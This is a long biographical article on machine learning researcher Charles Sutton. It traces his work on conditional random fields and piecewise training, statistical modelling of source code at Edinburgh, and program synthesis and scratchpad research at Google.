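# Charles Sutton: career in machine learning, from UMass Amherst to Edinburgh and Google DeepMind

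## Who is Charles Sutton, and how was he trained?

Charles Sutton is a machine learning researcher who has worked at Google since 2018, first in Google Brain and then in Google DeepMind. His early work was on conditional random fields, a family of statistical models that label all the words of a sentence together instead of one by one. He later turned to machine learning for computer code. Before moving to Google, he spent nine years on the faculty of the University of Edinburgh. He is easily confused with Richard Sutton, the pioneer of reinforcement learning, who also earned his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts (UMass) Amherst. Richard Sutton's adviser there, Andrew Barto, signed Charles Sutton's thesis as department chair.

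The dates below come from Sutton's *Biographical Sketch, Charles Sutton*, which he last updated in July 2023.

- 1999: BA in computer science and philosophy, St. Mary's College of Maryland
- 2007–2009: postdoctoral researcher, University of California, Berkeley
- 2008: PhD in computer science, UMass Amherst
- 2009–2014: Lecturer in Machine Learning, University of Edinburgh
- 2014–2022: Reader in Machine Learning, Edinburgh (a senior British rank, roughly an associate professor)
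- 2018 onwards: Research Scientist, Google
- 2022 onwards: Honorary Fellow, Edinburgh

### Graduate school

Sutton earned his master's degree and doctorate at UMass Amherst. His adviser was Andrew McCallum, who joined the faculty in 2002. UMass Amherst's *Andrew McCallum* profile describes him as a pioneer of conditional random fields. McCallum had introduced the method with John Lafferty and Fernando Pereira in 2001, so Sutton started working on it while it was new.

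McCallum also chaired the committee for Sutton's thesis, *Efficient Training Methods for Conditional Random Fields* (2008). In the acknowledgments, Sutton credits him with a sense for problems that are "theoretically interesting, practically important, and ripe for the attack". Sutton keeps some of this outlook in the research strategy on his Edinburgh homepage, *Research*, where he argues that a hard enough application forces people to invent new methods.

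The other influence on the thesis was a summer internship at Microsoft Research Cambridge with Tom Minka and Martin Szummer. Sutton thanks them for discussions of approximate inference, which means estimating the probabilities, or the best labelling, that a model implies. Two sections of the thesis first appeared as a technical report he wrote with Minka.

### Structured prediction and the linear chain

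Structured prediction means predicting many linked outputs at once. For example, a program that finds names in a news story might label each word as part of a person, a location, an organisation or none of these. Classifying each word separately would ignore how neighbouring labels depend on each other. "New York" is a location, but in "New York Times" the same two words are part of an organisation.

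A conditional random field (CRF) does this by scoring whole sets of labels given the observed data. In the simplest version, the linear chain, each label interacts directly only with the labels beside it. Sutton and McCallum (2010), in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*, write it as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\Big\{\sum_{k} \theta_k f_k(y_t, y_{t-1}, x_t)\Big\}$$

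Here $x$ is the sentence, $y_t$ is the label of word $t$, and $x_t$ contains the parts of the sentence that are useful at that position. Each feature $f_k$ is a test, for instance whether the word has a capital letter and the label is "person". Training sets the weights $\theta_k$. Adding up the weighted features along the sentence gives the labelling a score, and the exponential makes the score positive. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these exponentials over every possible labelling, makes the probabilities add up to one.

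If the sentence "Booth spoke" had only two possible labellings, person–other with a score of 2 and other–other with a score of 1, then person–other would have probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1) \approx 7.39/10.11 \approx 0.73$.

A conditional random field (CRF) assigns probabilities to labels, given the words. An older method, the hidden Markov model, assigns probabilities to the words as well, so its users have to model how a word's capital letter relates to its ending, its neighbours and so on. CRF users can add many overlapping features without modelling how they relate, and one well-known system had 3.8 million of them.

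Training is slow because it requires computing $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible labelling of a sentence. With 45 part-of-speech tags, a ten-word sentence has $45^{10}$ labellings, about 34 million billion. On a linear chain, the forward-backward algorithm stores and reuses partial sums, so the work grows only with the length of the sentence times the square of the number of labels. But training needs a new $Z(x)$ for every sentence each time the optimiser changes the weights, often dozens of times. Sutton reports that, on hardware of the day, training on 200,000 words with 11 labels took under two hours, and training on a million words with 45 labels took over a week. The difference is about what this growth rate implies, since five times the words and nearly seventeen times the squared label count mean 84 times the work, or seven days instead of two hours.

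### Skip-chain CRFs: the same name twice

A linear chain also directly links only neighboring labels. One seminar announcement in Sutton's data contained the line "Speaker: Robert Booth" and, elsewhere, a sentence describing Robert Booth as a manager of control engineering. The first mention clearly identifies him as the speaker, but the second doesn't on its own, and a linear-chain CRF mislabeled it.

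Sutton and McCallum addressed this problem with the skip-chain CRF, which keeps the chain and adds a link between every pair of identical capitalised words. Features on the new link combine the context around both mentions, so the word "Speaker:" beside one mention of "Booth" counts as evidence about the other.

Sutton tested the model on a collection of announcements, from which it had to extract the speaker, location, start time and end time. He scored it by F1, which combines precision (how much of what the model extracts is right) with recall (how much of what is there it finds). On speakers, F1 rose from 77.3 to 80.4. The links were meant to stop the model from getting a speaker word right in one place and wrong in another, and the number of such words fell from 30.2 to 4.8 per test set. Scores on the other three fields each fell by less than a point, and the overall average rose only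 from 90.2 to 90.6. Repeated words also should not always get the same label. For example, "China" is a place, but in "The China Daily" it is part of an organisation's name. Sutton credits Jenny Finkel and colleagues with a later extension that handles such exceptions.

The extra links turn the chain into a graph with loops, where the forward-backward shortcut no longer applies. Exact inference has to treat clusters of labels jointly, and the computation required grows exponentially with cluster size. In the worst announcement, the largest cluster had 61 labels, while a table over 14 was already too big for a 32-bit computer's memory. Sutton instead used belief propagation, an approximate method that passes estimates along the links until they settle. This worked only with careful initialisation. From a neutral starting point, training took over ten hours and the estimates did not always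 settle.

### Piecewise training

The thesis's main method for reducing the computation needed in training is piecewise training, which avoids most of the inference. It cuts the model into pieces, typically one for each link between labels, and trains each piece as if it were a separate small model. Prediction recombines the pieces and uses full inference over the whole model. The reasoning is that avoiding inference saves more computation in training, which goes through the examples repeatedly, than in prediction, which handles each new example once.

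Mathematically, the method replaces the global normalising sum with a product of local ones, and Sutton proves that

$$\log Z(x) \le \sum_{R} \log Z_R(x)$$

where $Z_R$ is the sum for piece $R$ alone. Three words with two possible labels each show why. The global sum has 8 terms. Two pieces, one covering words 1 and 2 and the other words 2 and 3, have 4 terms each, and multiplying them out gives 16. Eight of these are the original terms. In the other eight the two pieces disagree about the middle word. All the terms are positive, so the product can only be too large.

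Piecewise training therefore maximises a lower bound on the true objective. In a connected model the bound is always strictly below the objective, so good results are not guaranteed and the evidence for the method has to come from experiments. Minka had pointed out early on that the approximation closely resembles the one belief propagation starts from, which gives the method some theoretical support. Sutton showed that training with one link per piece amounts to stopping belief propagation before it has sent any messages.

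The natural alternative was pseudolikelihood, a method from the 1970s that trains each label given the true labels of its neighbours. Those true labels are unavailable at prediction time. McCallum and Sutton (2004) warned in *Piecewise Training with Parameter Independence Diagrams* that wrong neighbouring labels, of a kind absent from training, then make the model's scores unpredictable. For a fairer comparison, Sutton also tried a stronger "per-edge" version that predicts neighbouring labels in pairs. The table gives his F1 scores. The factorial CRF in the second row tags parts of speech and marks noun phrases at the same time.

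| Model and task | Piecewise | Pseudolikelihood | Per-edge pseudolikelihood | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear chain, names in news | 91.2 | 84.7 | 89.7 | 90.6 (exact) |
| Factorial CRF, noun phrases | 88.1 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 86.0 (belief propagation) |
| Skip-chain CRF, seminar location | 87.7 | 67.1 | 76.9 | 86.6 (belief propagation) |
| Skip-chain CRF, seminar speaker | 75.4 | 25.5 | 69.3 | 78.2 (belief propagation) |

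Piecewise training scores higher than both kinds of pseudolikelihood in every row, and much higher on speakers. Compared with full training, it scores higher in three rows and lower in the one that skip-chains were designed for. It is odd that a cruder method should do better, but McCallum and Sutton had seen the same thing in 2004. They attributed it to overfitting, because their piecewise model did worse than the ordinary CRF on the training data and better on new sentences. The scores are more credible because Sutton had tuned the penalty on large weights for belief propagation and reused it unchanged for the local methods. However, the factorial result comes from training sets of only 223 sentences.

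In the models with loops, piecewise training took about half the time: 0.83 hours against 1.8 for the factorial CRF, and 3.5 against 6.8 for the skip-chain. McCallum and Sutton had reported a larger speedup for linear chains in the abstract of their 2004 workshop paper, with training in less than one-fifth of the usual time and a significant gain in accuracy. They achieved that speedup in part-of-speech tagging, where training fell from 14 hours to two and a half and accuracy rose from 88.1% to 88.8%, on a small training set of 1,154 sentences. The speedup was much smaller for finding names, where training fell from 9 hours to 5 hours 35 minutes and F1 rose from 89.87 to 90.47. Those experiments also used an earlier variant of the method, which added extra "none of the above" outcomes to the training. The method is useful for models with loops, but by 2008 Sutton was writing that on a linear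 chain it has the same computational complexity as exact training, and that he did not recommend it there.

A reweighted version of piecewise training looked attractive in theory but performed worse on every task, lowering the location score from 87.7 to 75.5. Plain piecewise training slows down when each label can take very many values, so Sutton proposed a hybrid with pseudolikelihood for that case. On his language data, the hybrid kept most of the piecewise method's accuracy. In a separate chapter, he speeds up belief propagation, in some cases fivefold, by estimating which messages are worth sending instead of computing them all first.

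### The tutorial, and what became of CRFs

Many more people have probably learned about CRFs from Sutton's tutorial with McCallum than from the thesis. The two posted the tutorial in November 2010, and the journal version, Sutton and McCallum (2011), is 107 pages long. They assume no knowledge of graphical models and present the CRF as an extension of logistic regression, a classifier that most people who work with data already know.

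They also covered practical details that research papers tend to leave out, including how to keep a computer from rounding long products of small numbers to zero, how training time grows on standard problems, and which software packages to use. Some of the advice is counterintuitive, such as keeping features that never occur in the training data. Sutton and McCallum explain that this usually improves accuracy, because a negative weight on such a feature makes the unseen combination less likely. A biologist or a computer vision researcher could start with no background and build a working model.

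Neural models have since displaced CRFs in most language tasks. Sutton had compared the two approaches in the introduction to his thesis. Neural networks capture the links between outputs through a shared hidden layer, whereas a CRF connects the outputs directly, and he argued that for some problems the direct connections make the hidden layer unnecessary. Leaving it out makes training easier, because the optimiser cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. He expected hidden layers to help with harder problems, and many language tasks turned out to be of that kind.

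### Berkeley, 2007–2009

Sutton was a postdoc at Berkeley when he submitted the thesis. He worked there with Michael I. Jordan, a leading figure in statistical machine learning, and joined the RAD Lab, which studied how to design and manage data-centre applications. Its systems researchers included David Patterson, Randy Katz, Armando Fox and Anthony Joseph. Sutton approached data-centre problems with the same tools he had used for the very different task of labelling sentences.

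A large web service behaves like a network of queues, with requests waiting their turn at one machine after another. Engineers would like to know why a request was slow, and the total time alone will not tell them. Suppose a request reaches a machine at 10 milliseconds, the request ahead of it leaves at 14, and it leaves itself at 17. It spent seven milliseconds there, but only three of them in service. The other four were waiting, which points to an overloaded machine and not a slow one. For a single server that takes requests in order, the rule is

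$$s_i = d_i - \max(a_i, d_{i-1})$$

where $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the arrival and departure times of request $i$, and $s_i$ is its service time.

If every arrival and departure is recorded, this takes only subtraction. But recording them all is impractical for a busy service, and each missing time affects the calculation for the requests behind it. In *Bayesian inference for queueing networks and modeling of internet services*, Sutton and Jordan (2011) treat the missing times as unknown variables in a probabilistic model. They then use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method, to draw many plausible sets of values for the missing times and the parameters of the queues. They knew of no earlier work on inference in queueing networks with missing data.

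In a first version of the approach, *Probabilistic Inference in Queueing Networks* (2008), Sutton and Jordan recovered service times accurately from only 1% of the available records. They tested it on simulated networks and one real web application. The 2011 evaluation again used a single benchmark application, so it was still unclear how well the method would work in a large commercial data centre.

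Sutton also co-authored the Berkeley group's 2008 study *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, with Nelson, Barreno and others. They attacked the spam filter SpamBayes by adding emails full of ordinary words to its training data, so that it learned to treat those words as signs of spam. With 101 such emails, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that it was useless.

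In June 2009 the head of Edinburgh's School of Informatics announced Sutton's appointment as a lecturer. The announcement, titled *Charles Sutton*, begins with his Berkeley work on statistical methods for controlling, visualising and diagnosing large web applications, and mentions his thesis on CRFs only at the end.

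## What did he build at Edinburgh, and with whom?

### Posts at Edinburgh and the Turing Institute

Sutton's lectureship at Edinburgh was a permanent job, similar to an assistant professorship elsewhere. The Scottish Informatics and Computer Science Alliance, a partnership of Scottish universities, funded his post, according to *Research*.

By March 2016, two years after his promotion to Reader, he was directing the Centre for Doctoral Training in Data Science, according to his University of Edinburgh homepage. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, supports such centres to train PhD students in groups. In September 2016 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science, named him a Faculty Fellow.

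That December he helped organise a workshop on AI for data science at NIPS, a major machine learning conference, with Chris Williams of Edinburgh, Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge and others. In August 2017 the three of them, with Ian Horrocks of Oxford, announced a Turing Institute project called Artificial Intelligence for Data Analytics. Analysts have to clean and plot data as well as run a machine learning method on it, then evaluate the results and keep checking them over time. Sutton's group said on its University of Edinburgh page that it was building AI tools to make each of these steps much faster.

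### From sentences to source code

Sutton's work on CRFs had been mostly about text. In 2012 Abram Hindle and colleagues showed that a language model, which assigns probabilities to sequences of words, works well on computer code. Within a year Sutton and his PhD student Miltiadis (Miltos) Allamanis were training a much larger language model on code.

In *Statistical Analysis of Computer Program Text*, a talk at Amazon's Edinburgh office, Sutton (2017) explained why he studied code. Programmers have written billions of lines of code, and much of it is free to download. It contains a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down as rules, such as how to make a program easy to read or how to use a popular library well. Because people write code partly for other people, he expected tools that work on human language to extract some of this knowledge.

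Human-written code is repetitive enough for statistical language models to predict it, a property researchers call the naturalness of code. Sutton set out the case at length with Allamanis, Earl Barr of University College London and Premkumar Devanbu of the University of California, Davis, in *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017), which appeared in a journal in 2018. The survey divides the hypothesis into three claims: software is a form of human communication, large collections of code have statistical properties like those of text, and toolmakers can use these properties to build better tools.

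The third claim isn't obvious, because renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program does, and most program analysis therefore ignores names. Allamanis and colleagues argue that programmers prefer to write and read code in familiar forms, which makes its patterns informative about what the code means. Probabilities are useful even when a program's text is fully known, because a tool often has to guess at something outside the text, such as what the programmer will type next or which piece of code an ambiguous bug report refers to.

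They contrast this approach with the older one of treating programs as mathematical objects and proving things about them. A proof covers every case, while a statistical tool is designed to be right in most cases. Mistakes matter more in code than in prose, because a reader can usually understand a sentence that contains one, but swapping two arguments of a function can completely change what a program does. They therefore recommend combining the two approaches, for example by having a statistical model propose code and then filtering its proposals with strict formal rules.

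Code also contains far more new words than text does, because programmers have to name every new variable and function. These names, called identifiers, account for almost 70% of the characters in code. Much of the work Sutton and his students did on code at Edinburgh was about how to predict them.

### A billion tokens of Java

For *Mining Source Code Repositories at Massive Scale using Language Modeling* (2013), Allamanis and Sutton built the first language model to be trained on more than a billion tokens of code, where a token is a single name, keyword or symbol. They downloaded Java projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and kept only those that someone had "forked", or copied in order to modify, as a rough filter for quality. After removing duplicates, they had 14,807 projects with 352 million lines, about 100 times as much code as Hindle's group had used. They trained the model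 on about three-quarters of the lines and tested it on the rest, which came from separate projects so that it could not score well by memorising a project's own vocabulary.

Their model was a trigram model, which predicts each token from the two before it. In its simplest form it only needs to count:

$$P(t_m \mid t_{m-2}, t_{m-1}) = \frac{c(t_{m-2}\, t_{m-1}\, t_m)}{c(t_{m-2}\, t_{m-1})}$$

where $c$ is the number of times a sequence appears in the training code. A correction called smoothing sets aside a little probability for sequences that never appeared. After the tokens `throw new`, for instance, the model gave `NullPointerException`, a common Java error, a probability of 2.8%.

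They scored the model by cross-entropy, the average number of bits of surprise per token:

$$H = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log_2 P(t_m \mid t_{m-2}, t_{m-1})$$

A lower score is better, and $2^H$, the perplexity, is roughly the number of options the model chooses between at each step. The new model averaged 4.9 bits, compared with the 6 bits Hindle's group had reported. Perplexity therefore fell by about half, from $2^6 = 64$ to $2^{4.9} \approx 30$, though Allamanis and Sutton describe the drop as an order of magnitude. The two groups tested on different code, so the comparison is approximate.

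To find out what the extra data had taught the model, they replaced every identifier and literal with a placeholder, so that the model had to predict only that a name would come next, not which name. This version stopped improving after about 100,000 lines of training code, while the full model was still improving after millions. A trigram model therefore learns all it can about Java's grammar quite quickly, and nearly everything it gains from more data is about names.

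Variable names were the hardest to predict, adding about 0.9 bits per token compared with the placeholder version. Type names added about 0.5, and the names of methods (Java's functions) only 0.2. But variable names were the only kind that became noticeably easier to predict with more data. For every thousand lines of code, the average test project introduced 56 identifiers that did not appear in the training code.

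Allamanis and Sutton also proposed using the model to measure code complexity, reasoning that code that is hard to predict is hard to understand. They scored each method by adding up the surprise of its tokens. The score correlated at 0.85 with the method's number of lines and at 0.80 with its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code. Some of the correlation with length is automatic, because a longer method has more tokens to add up. An anonymous reviewer objected that complexity might depend only on structure, not on names. Allamanis and Sutton replied that unfamiliar terms make code harder for people to understand, too.

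The reply is reasonable, but one of their own examples shows a problem with the measure. The CountryCode project, which is just a list of the world's country codes, had a cross-entropy of 9.88 bits per token, about twice the average. A related measure based only on how surprising the identifiers are did better. On Rhino, a JavaScript system that was not in the training data, it separated general-purpose utility classes from the program's core logic, which could help programmers find code worth reusing.

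In 2023 the conference Mining Software Repositories gave the paper one of its two Most Influential Paper awards. It praised the paper's pioneering use of large language models on code, which had become "extremely relevant and timely after 10 years". The paper's model looked back only two tokens, which makes it very different from the models that write software now. But the finding that more data kept helping, even across unrelated projects, has held up well.

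### Learning how a project names things

In "Learning Natural Coding Conventions" (2014), Allamanis, Barr, Christian Bird and Sutton presented Naturalize, a system that learns naming and layout conventions from a project's existing code and suggests changes to make code follow them. Many of these conventions are not written down, so newcomers learn them by reading the code or from reviewers' complaints.

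Naturalize uses a language model to compare possible names. Suppose a project nearly always calls a caught error `e`, and a new contributor calls one `problem`. The system can try `e` and other candidates in its place and compare how probable each makes the surrounding code. If `e` scores much higher than `problem`, Naturalize suggests the change. Nobody has to write a rule about error names, and a project with a different habit would get a different suggestion.

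A tool like this is useful only if it withholds doubtful suggestions, since programmers will soon turn off one that keeps making bad ones. The thesis that grew out of this work, *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, 2016), reports 90% accuracy for variable names when the system makes suggestions only at the 20% of locations where it is most confident. This is a good result for a practical tool, but it leaves out the other 80% of locations, where names are harder to predict. Outside programmers also accepted some of the suggestions. The thesis reprints discussions of proposed changes from four open-source projects, including the testing tool JUnit and the search engine Elasticsearch.

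Naming a whole method is harder because the name has to summarise what the code does. For this task Allamanis used a neural network that builds a name piece by piece and can copy pieces from the method's body. It reached an F1 score of 51% when allowed five suggestions.

Sutton and Allamanis also looked for coding conventions that span more than a single name. Their system HAGGIS finds idioms, small patterns of code that programmers use repeatedly for one purpose, such as a standard way of looping over a list. It searches the tree structure of programs for recurring fragments. With Jaroslav Fowkes, Sutton developed a related method for finding library functions that programmers tend to call together.

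Sutton's University of Edinburgh biography lists an ACM Distinguished Paper Award from FSE 2014, the software engineering conference where the Naturalize and HAGGIS papers appeared. From 2016 to 2019 he had an EPSRC grant, LUCID, for using natural language analysis to make software clearer.

### Names the model has never seen

A neural language model normally has a fixed vocabulary, with a list of learned numbers for each word. This works badly for code. The training set from 2013 contained 12.7 million distinct tokens, and storing 512 numbers for each would take 6.5 billion numbers, not counting those needed to model how tokens combine. The model would still have no entry for new names that programmers invented later.

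Rafael-Michael Karampatsis, another of Sutton's PhD students, worked on this problem with Sutton and three co-authors in *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020). They split names into smaller units with byte pair encoding. This method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in the training code into a new unit, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single units, while rare ones remain split into several.

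Suppose a programmer writes a variable called `penguinCount`, which appears nowhere in the training data. A model with a vocabulary of whole names can only treat it as "unknown". A subword model might split it into `pen`, `gu`, `in` and `Count`, all of which it has seen in other names. It then predicts the pieces one after another and multiplies their probabilities:

$$P(\texttt{penguinCount}) = P(\texttt{pen}) \times P(\texttt{gu} \mid \texttt{pen}) \times P(\texttt{in} \mid \texttt{pengu}) \times P(\texttt{Count} \mid \texttt{penguin})$$

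Each probability also depends on the code before the name. If the four values were 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the whole name would have a probability of 0.0001, which is small but above zero. The pieces also help the model predict the code after the name. Many variables in its training data end in `Count`, so it can predict that the program will set this one to zero or add one to it.

Other researchers had tried simpler ways of shrinking the vocabulary, but Karampatsis (2021), in *Scalable deep learning for bug detection*, found that the most common methods still left it too large to manage. His subword model had lower perplexity than earlier language models and completed code better in several programming languages. It was also better at highlighting buggy code.

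Sutton won his other ACM Distinguished Paper Award at ICSE 2020, where this paper appeared. Large language models now routinely split code into subword units, which is why coding assistants can handle newly invented variable names.

Karampatsis also collected a large set of real Java bugs that programmers had fixed by changing a single statement. Many automatic repair tools look only for such simple bugs, but nobody had good data on how common these bugs were. The ones he collected occurred about once in every 2,000 lines of code.

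### Topic models and VEEGAN

Outside his research on code, Sutton worked with his PhD student Akash Srivastava on making probabilistic models faster and more reliable to train. Their 2017 paper on topic models concerned a method that describes each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of likely words. Traditionally, working out the mixture takes a new round of calculation for every document. Srivastava and Sutton instead trained a neural network to estimate a document's topics directly from its words, so the same trained network can be used on every later document. Srivastava (2019), in *Deep generative modelling for amortised variational inference*, reports better results than traditional methods in a fraction of the time. VEEGAN, also from 2017, addressed a fault called mode collapse in generative adversarial networks, in which one network turns random noise into, for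 example, images, and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network can succeed while producing only a few kinds of image, such as 1s and 7s when the training data has all ten digits. VEEGAN adds a third network, trained to turn each image back into the noise it came from. If many different noise inputs produce the same 7, the third network cannot identify which one was used, and training penalises the first network for this. Sutton presented the method at the University of Oxford in March 2019 and said that it kept the original networks' guarantee of matching the true distribution as the amount of data grows without limit.

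### Charles's Uncertain People

Sutton's research group called itself CUP, for "Charles's Uncertain People". A subgroup, MAST, worked on code. CUP held a reading session, open to anyone, every Friday afternoon, and it required its special interest groups to have catchy acronyms.

Allamanis is the member whose work overlaps most with Sutton's. Sutton and Andrew Gordon supervised Allamanis's PhD, and Microsoft Research paid for its first three years. In his acknowledgments, Allamanis recalls "hundreds of hours in discussions and emails" with Sutton and says Sutton taught him a taste for research problems. Sutton had thanked McCallum for something very similar eight years earlier. Allamanis also describes Barr as a remote PhD adviser who patiently explained programming languages and software engineering to him.

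Allamanis's thesis won the 2019 Distinguished Dissertation award, a national computing prize from BCS (the Chartered Institute for IT) and the Council of Professors and Heads of Computing. He was at Microsoft Research in Cambridge at the time, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Informatics Alum wins the Distinguished Dissertation* (2019). He has since moved to Google DeepMind, according to Researchr's *Miltiadis Allamanis* profile.

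Sutton supervised at least five other doctoral students, most of them jointly with Edinburgh colleagues:

- **Krzysztof Geras**, with Amos Storkey. Geras (2018), in *Exploiting diversity for efficient machine learning*, questions the habit of starting from scratch on every new learning problem.
- **Akash Srivastava**, with Michael Gutmann, who was also a co-author of VEEGAN. By 2023 Srivastava was at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab.
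- **Rafael-Michael Karampatsis**, with Mirella Lapata, a specialist in natural language processing.
- **Kai Xu**, with Iain Murray. Xu (2022), in *Robust and efficient inference and learning algorithms for generative models*, presents two methods for inference in generative models and two for training them. Xu was also the main developer of AdvancedHMC, a sampling package that the probabilistic programming language Turing uses.
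- **Lazar Valkov**, another co-author of VEEGAN. On his homepage, Valkov gives his position as postdoctoral researcher at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab.

Srivastava, Karampatsis and Xu completed their theses after Sutton left for Google in 2018, and he kept working with some of his former students. *A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning* (2023), which he wrote with Valkov, Srivastava and others, deals with systems that are given one problem after another and build a network for each from reusable parts. Testing a combination of parts normally means training a network, and there are too many combinations to test them all, so the paper uses a probabilistic model to estimate, with little computation, which ones are promising.

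## What has he worked on at Google, and what is his role now?

### The move to Google

Sutton writes on his Google profile that he joined the company in January 2018. In a September 2018 entry on his University of Edinburgh homepage, he announces that he has moved to Mountain View, California, as a research scientist at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group. He doesn't explain the gap between the dates, but he may have started work before relocating. By that September he had stopped taking students at Edinburgh.

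In 2023 Google merged Google Brain with its London laboratory DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Sutton's University of Edinburgh biography from that July lists Google DeepMind as his employer. In October 2024 the university still listed him as an Honorary Fellow in its Institute for Computing Systems Architecture.

### BUSTLE: building programs from small pieces

At Edinburgh, Sutton had mostly worked on finding patterns in programs that people had written. Much of his early work at Google was on program synthesis, which means generating a program automatically from examples, a description or another specification. For example, a spreadsheet user might type "PA" next to "product area" and "VP" next to "Vice president", and want a formula that fills in the rest of the column.

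There are far too many possible formulas to try them all. In *BUSTLE* (2020), Odena, Shi and colleagues, among them Sutton, searched from the bottom up. Their system starts with the input and a few constants, such as a space or the number 1, and combines them into larger and larger expressions. It runs each new expression on all the examples straight away, and if two expressions give the same results it keeps only one. These are the useful pieces for the acronym task:

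| Piece | "product area" | "Vice president" |
|---|---|---|
| First letter | p | V |
| Position of the space | 8 | 5 |
| Letter after the space | a | p |
| The two letters joined | pa | Vp |
| The same in capitals | PA | VP |

One formula that does this has 13 parts, counting every function, input and constant. An ordinary bottom-up search tries expressions in order of size, so it would have to go through the smaller ones first, and nearly all of them are useless.

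BUSTLE adds a small neural network that estimates how likely each intermediate result is to be part of a solution. The network receives the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the desired output contains the result, rather than the text itself. For the first letters "p" and "V", the answer is mixed, because "VP" contains "V" but "PA" has no lower-case "p". If the question ignores capitals, the answer is yes for both examples, which suggests that the first letter is worth keeping. Odena and Sutton had introduced these lists of answers, called property signatures, in an earlier paper.

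The network's estimate then changes the expression's place in the queue:

$$w' = w + 5 - \delta$$

Here $w$ is the weight the search would normally give the expression based on its size, and $\delta$ ranges from 0 for a probability below 10% to 5 for one above 60%. A promising expression keeps its weight, but the search treats an unpromising one as if it had up to five extra parts, and so builds on it later or not at all.

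The network had to be fast because running a short expression takes far less time than running even a small network. The yes-or-no questions made that speed possible, and together with the network they took only about 20% of the running time. Odena and colleagues trained the network on 200,000 examples from randomly generated programs, and it still worked on tasks that people had written.

BUSTLE solved 31 of 38 new tasks within 30 seconds. On 89 tasks from a program synthesis competition, hand-written rules of thumb did slightly better than the network, and combining the two did best on both sets. Consulting a network only once, before the search began, solved no more tasks than using no network, so the guidance had to come during the search.

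In CrossBeam, a 2022 follow-up, the network itself chooses which earlier pieces to combine. The network learns from its own searches, an approach that comes partly from structured prediction, the field Sutton started in.

### Writing Python from a description

BUSTLE wrote formulas in a small language designed for editing text. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Austin, Odena and colleagues asked whether language models could write Python, a general-purpose language, from a description in English. Sutton, the last of the eleven authors, gave scientific advice, fine-tuned the models on the paper's main benchmark and did much of the writing.

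The models had between 244 million and 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their training data consisted of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, and included code only from pages such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites. Austin and colleagues tested the models on a new benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), which has 974 tasks meant for entry-level programmers. Each task has a short description, a reference solution and three tests. Half of the reference solutions are at most five lines long.

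Given a few worked examples, the largest model solved 59.6% of the test problems. This was a generous measure, because a problem counted as solved if any of the model's 80 programs for it passed all three tests. Fine-tuning on just 374 more problems added about 10 percentage points at most model sizes. Larger models consistently did better, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

The model made some mistakes by confusing a problem with a more common one. When asked for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, it returned the largest digit. Austin and colleagues called these "linguistic off-by-one" errors.

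They also tested whether people could help the model, using 50 problems from a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. With a single attempt and no help, the model solved 30%. Participants then gave it one-sentence hints, without writing large pieces of code for it. One hint raised the share to 55%, and four raised it to over 65%. A single hint helped more than giving the model five attempts. One problem was described as finding the most common words, but the tests required the program to return only the top four, in descending order. The model had the tests too but missed this, while a person noticed it and told the model. The experiment was small, but it came more than a year before chatbots made this way of programming familiar.

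The models were much worse at predicting a program's output. Given a correct program and an input, the largest model predicted the output correctly only 16.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 28.6% when it was given a description and two examples of inputs and outputs instead of the code. It seems to have relied on the pattern in the examples rather than working through the program.

### Scratchpads

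Part of the problem was that the models had to answer immediately. A transformer, the type of neural network behind them, does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, however hard the question is. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), again including Sutton, let the model write out intermediate steps in what they called a scratchpad before giving its final answer.

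To add 29 and 57, the model first copies the problem and notes a carry of 0. It adds 9 and 7, writes down 6 and notes a carry of 1. It then adds 2, 5 and the carry, and writes 8 in front of the 6 to get 86. Each step is easy, and the model can reread what it has written instead of keeping everything in its internal state.

Nye and colleagues trained models on sums with up to eight digits and tested them on sums with nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one improved as they got larger. To check whether the worked steps had helped just by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers took models trained with scratchpads and retrained them to answer directly. The retrained models did no better than ones that had never used a scratchpad, so the benefit came largely from writing out the steps when answering.

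For Python programs, the scratchpad lists each line as the program reaches it, along with the value of every variable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the human-written programs, the model had to get the output right for all three test inputs.

| Task | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, four examples in the prompt | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| Polynomials, after fine-tuning | 31.8 | 50.7 |
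| Simple artificial programs, after fine-tuning | 20 | 41.5 |
| Human-written programs, 374 training tasks | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| Human-written programs, 17,000 extra training programs | 5.1 | 17.3 |

The fourth row shows that scratchpads lowered the score when there was little training data. Nye and colleagues got more data by having the model write thousands of programs and running them to record the true steps. Programs that failed to solve their original problem were still usable, because the record of what they did was accurate. Adding two more collections of code raised the scratchpad score to 26.6%.

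These scores cover only programs whose steps fit into 512 tokens, so longer programs might well have been harder. The training also lowered the share of problems the model solved when asked to write programs, from 62% to 54%.

Nye and colleagues suggested that models might learn to use scratchpads by being rewarded for correct answers, without worked examples. AI companies later trained their reasoning models in broadly this way. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the use of written steps as a working memory back to Nye and colleagues. It also points out that a scratchpad doesn't check whether each step follows from the one before.

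### Invariants, data analysis and PaLM

Sutton returned to scratchpads in work on program invariants, facts that are true every time a program reaches a certain point. For instance, in a loop over a list, the position counter might never exceed the list's length. Invariants help programmers find bugs and prove that code is correct.

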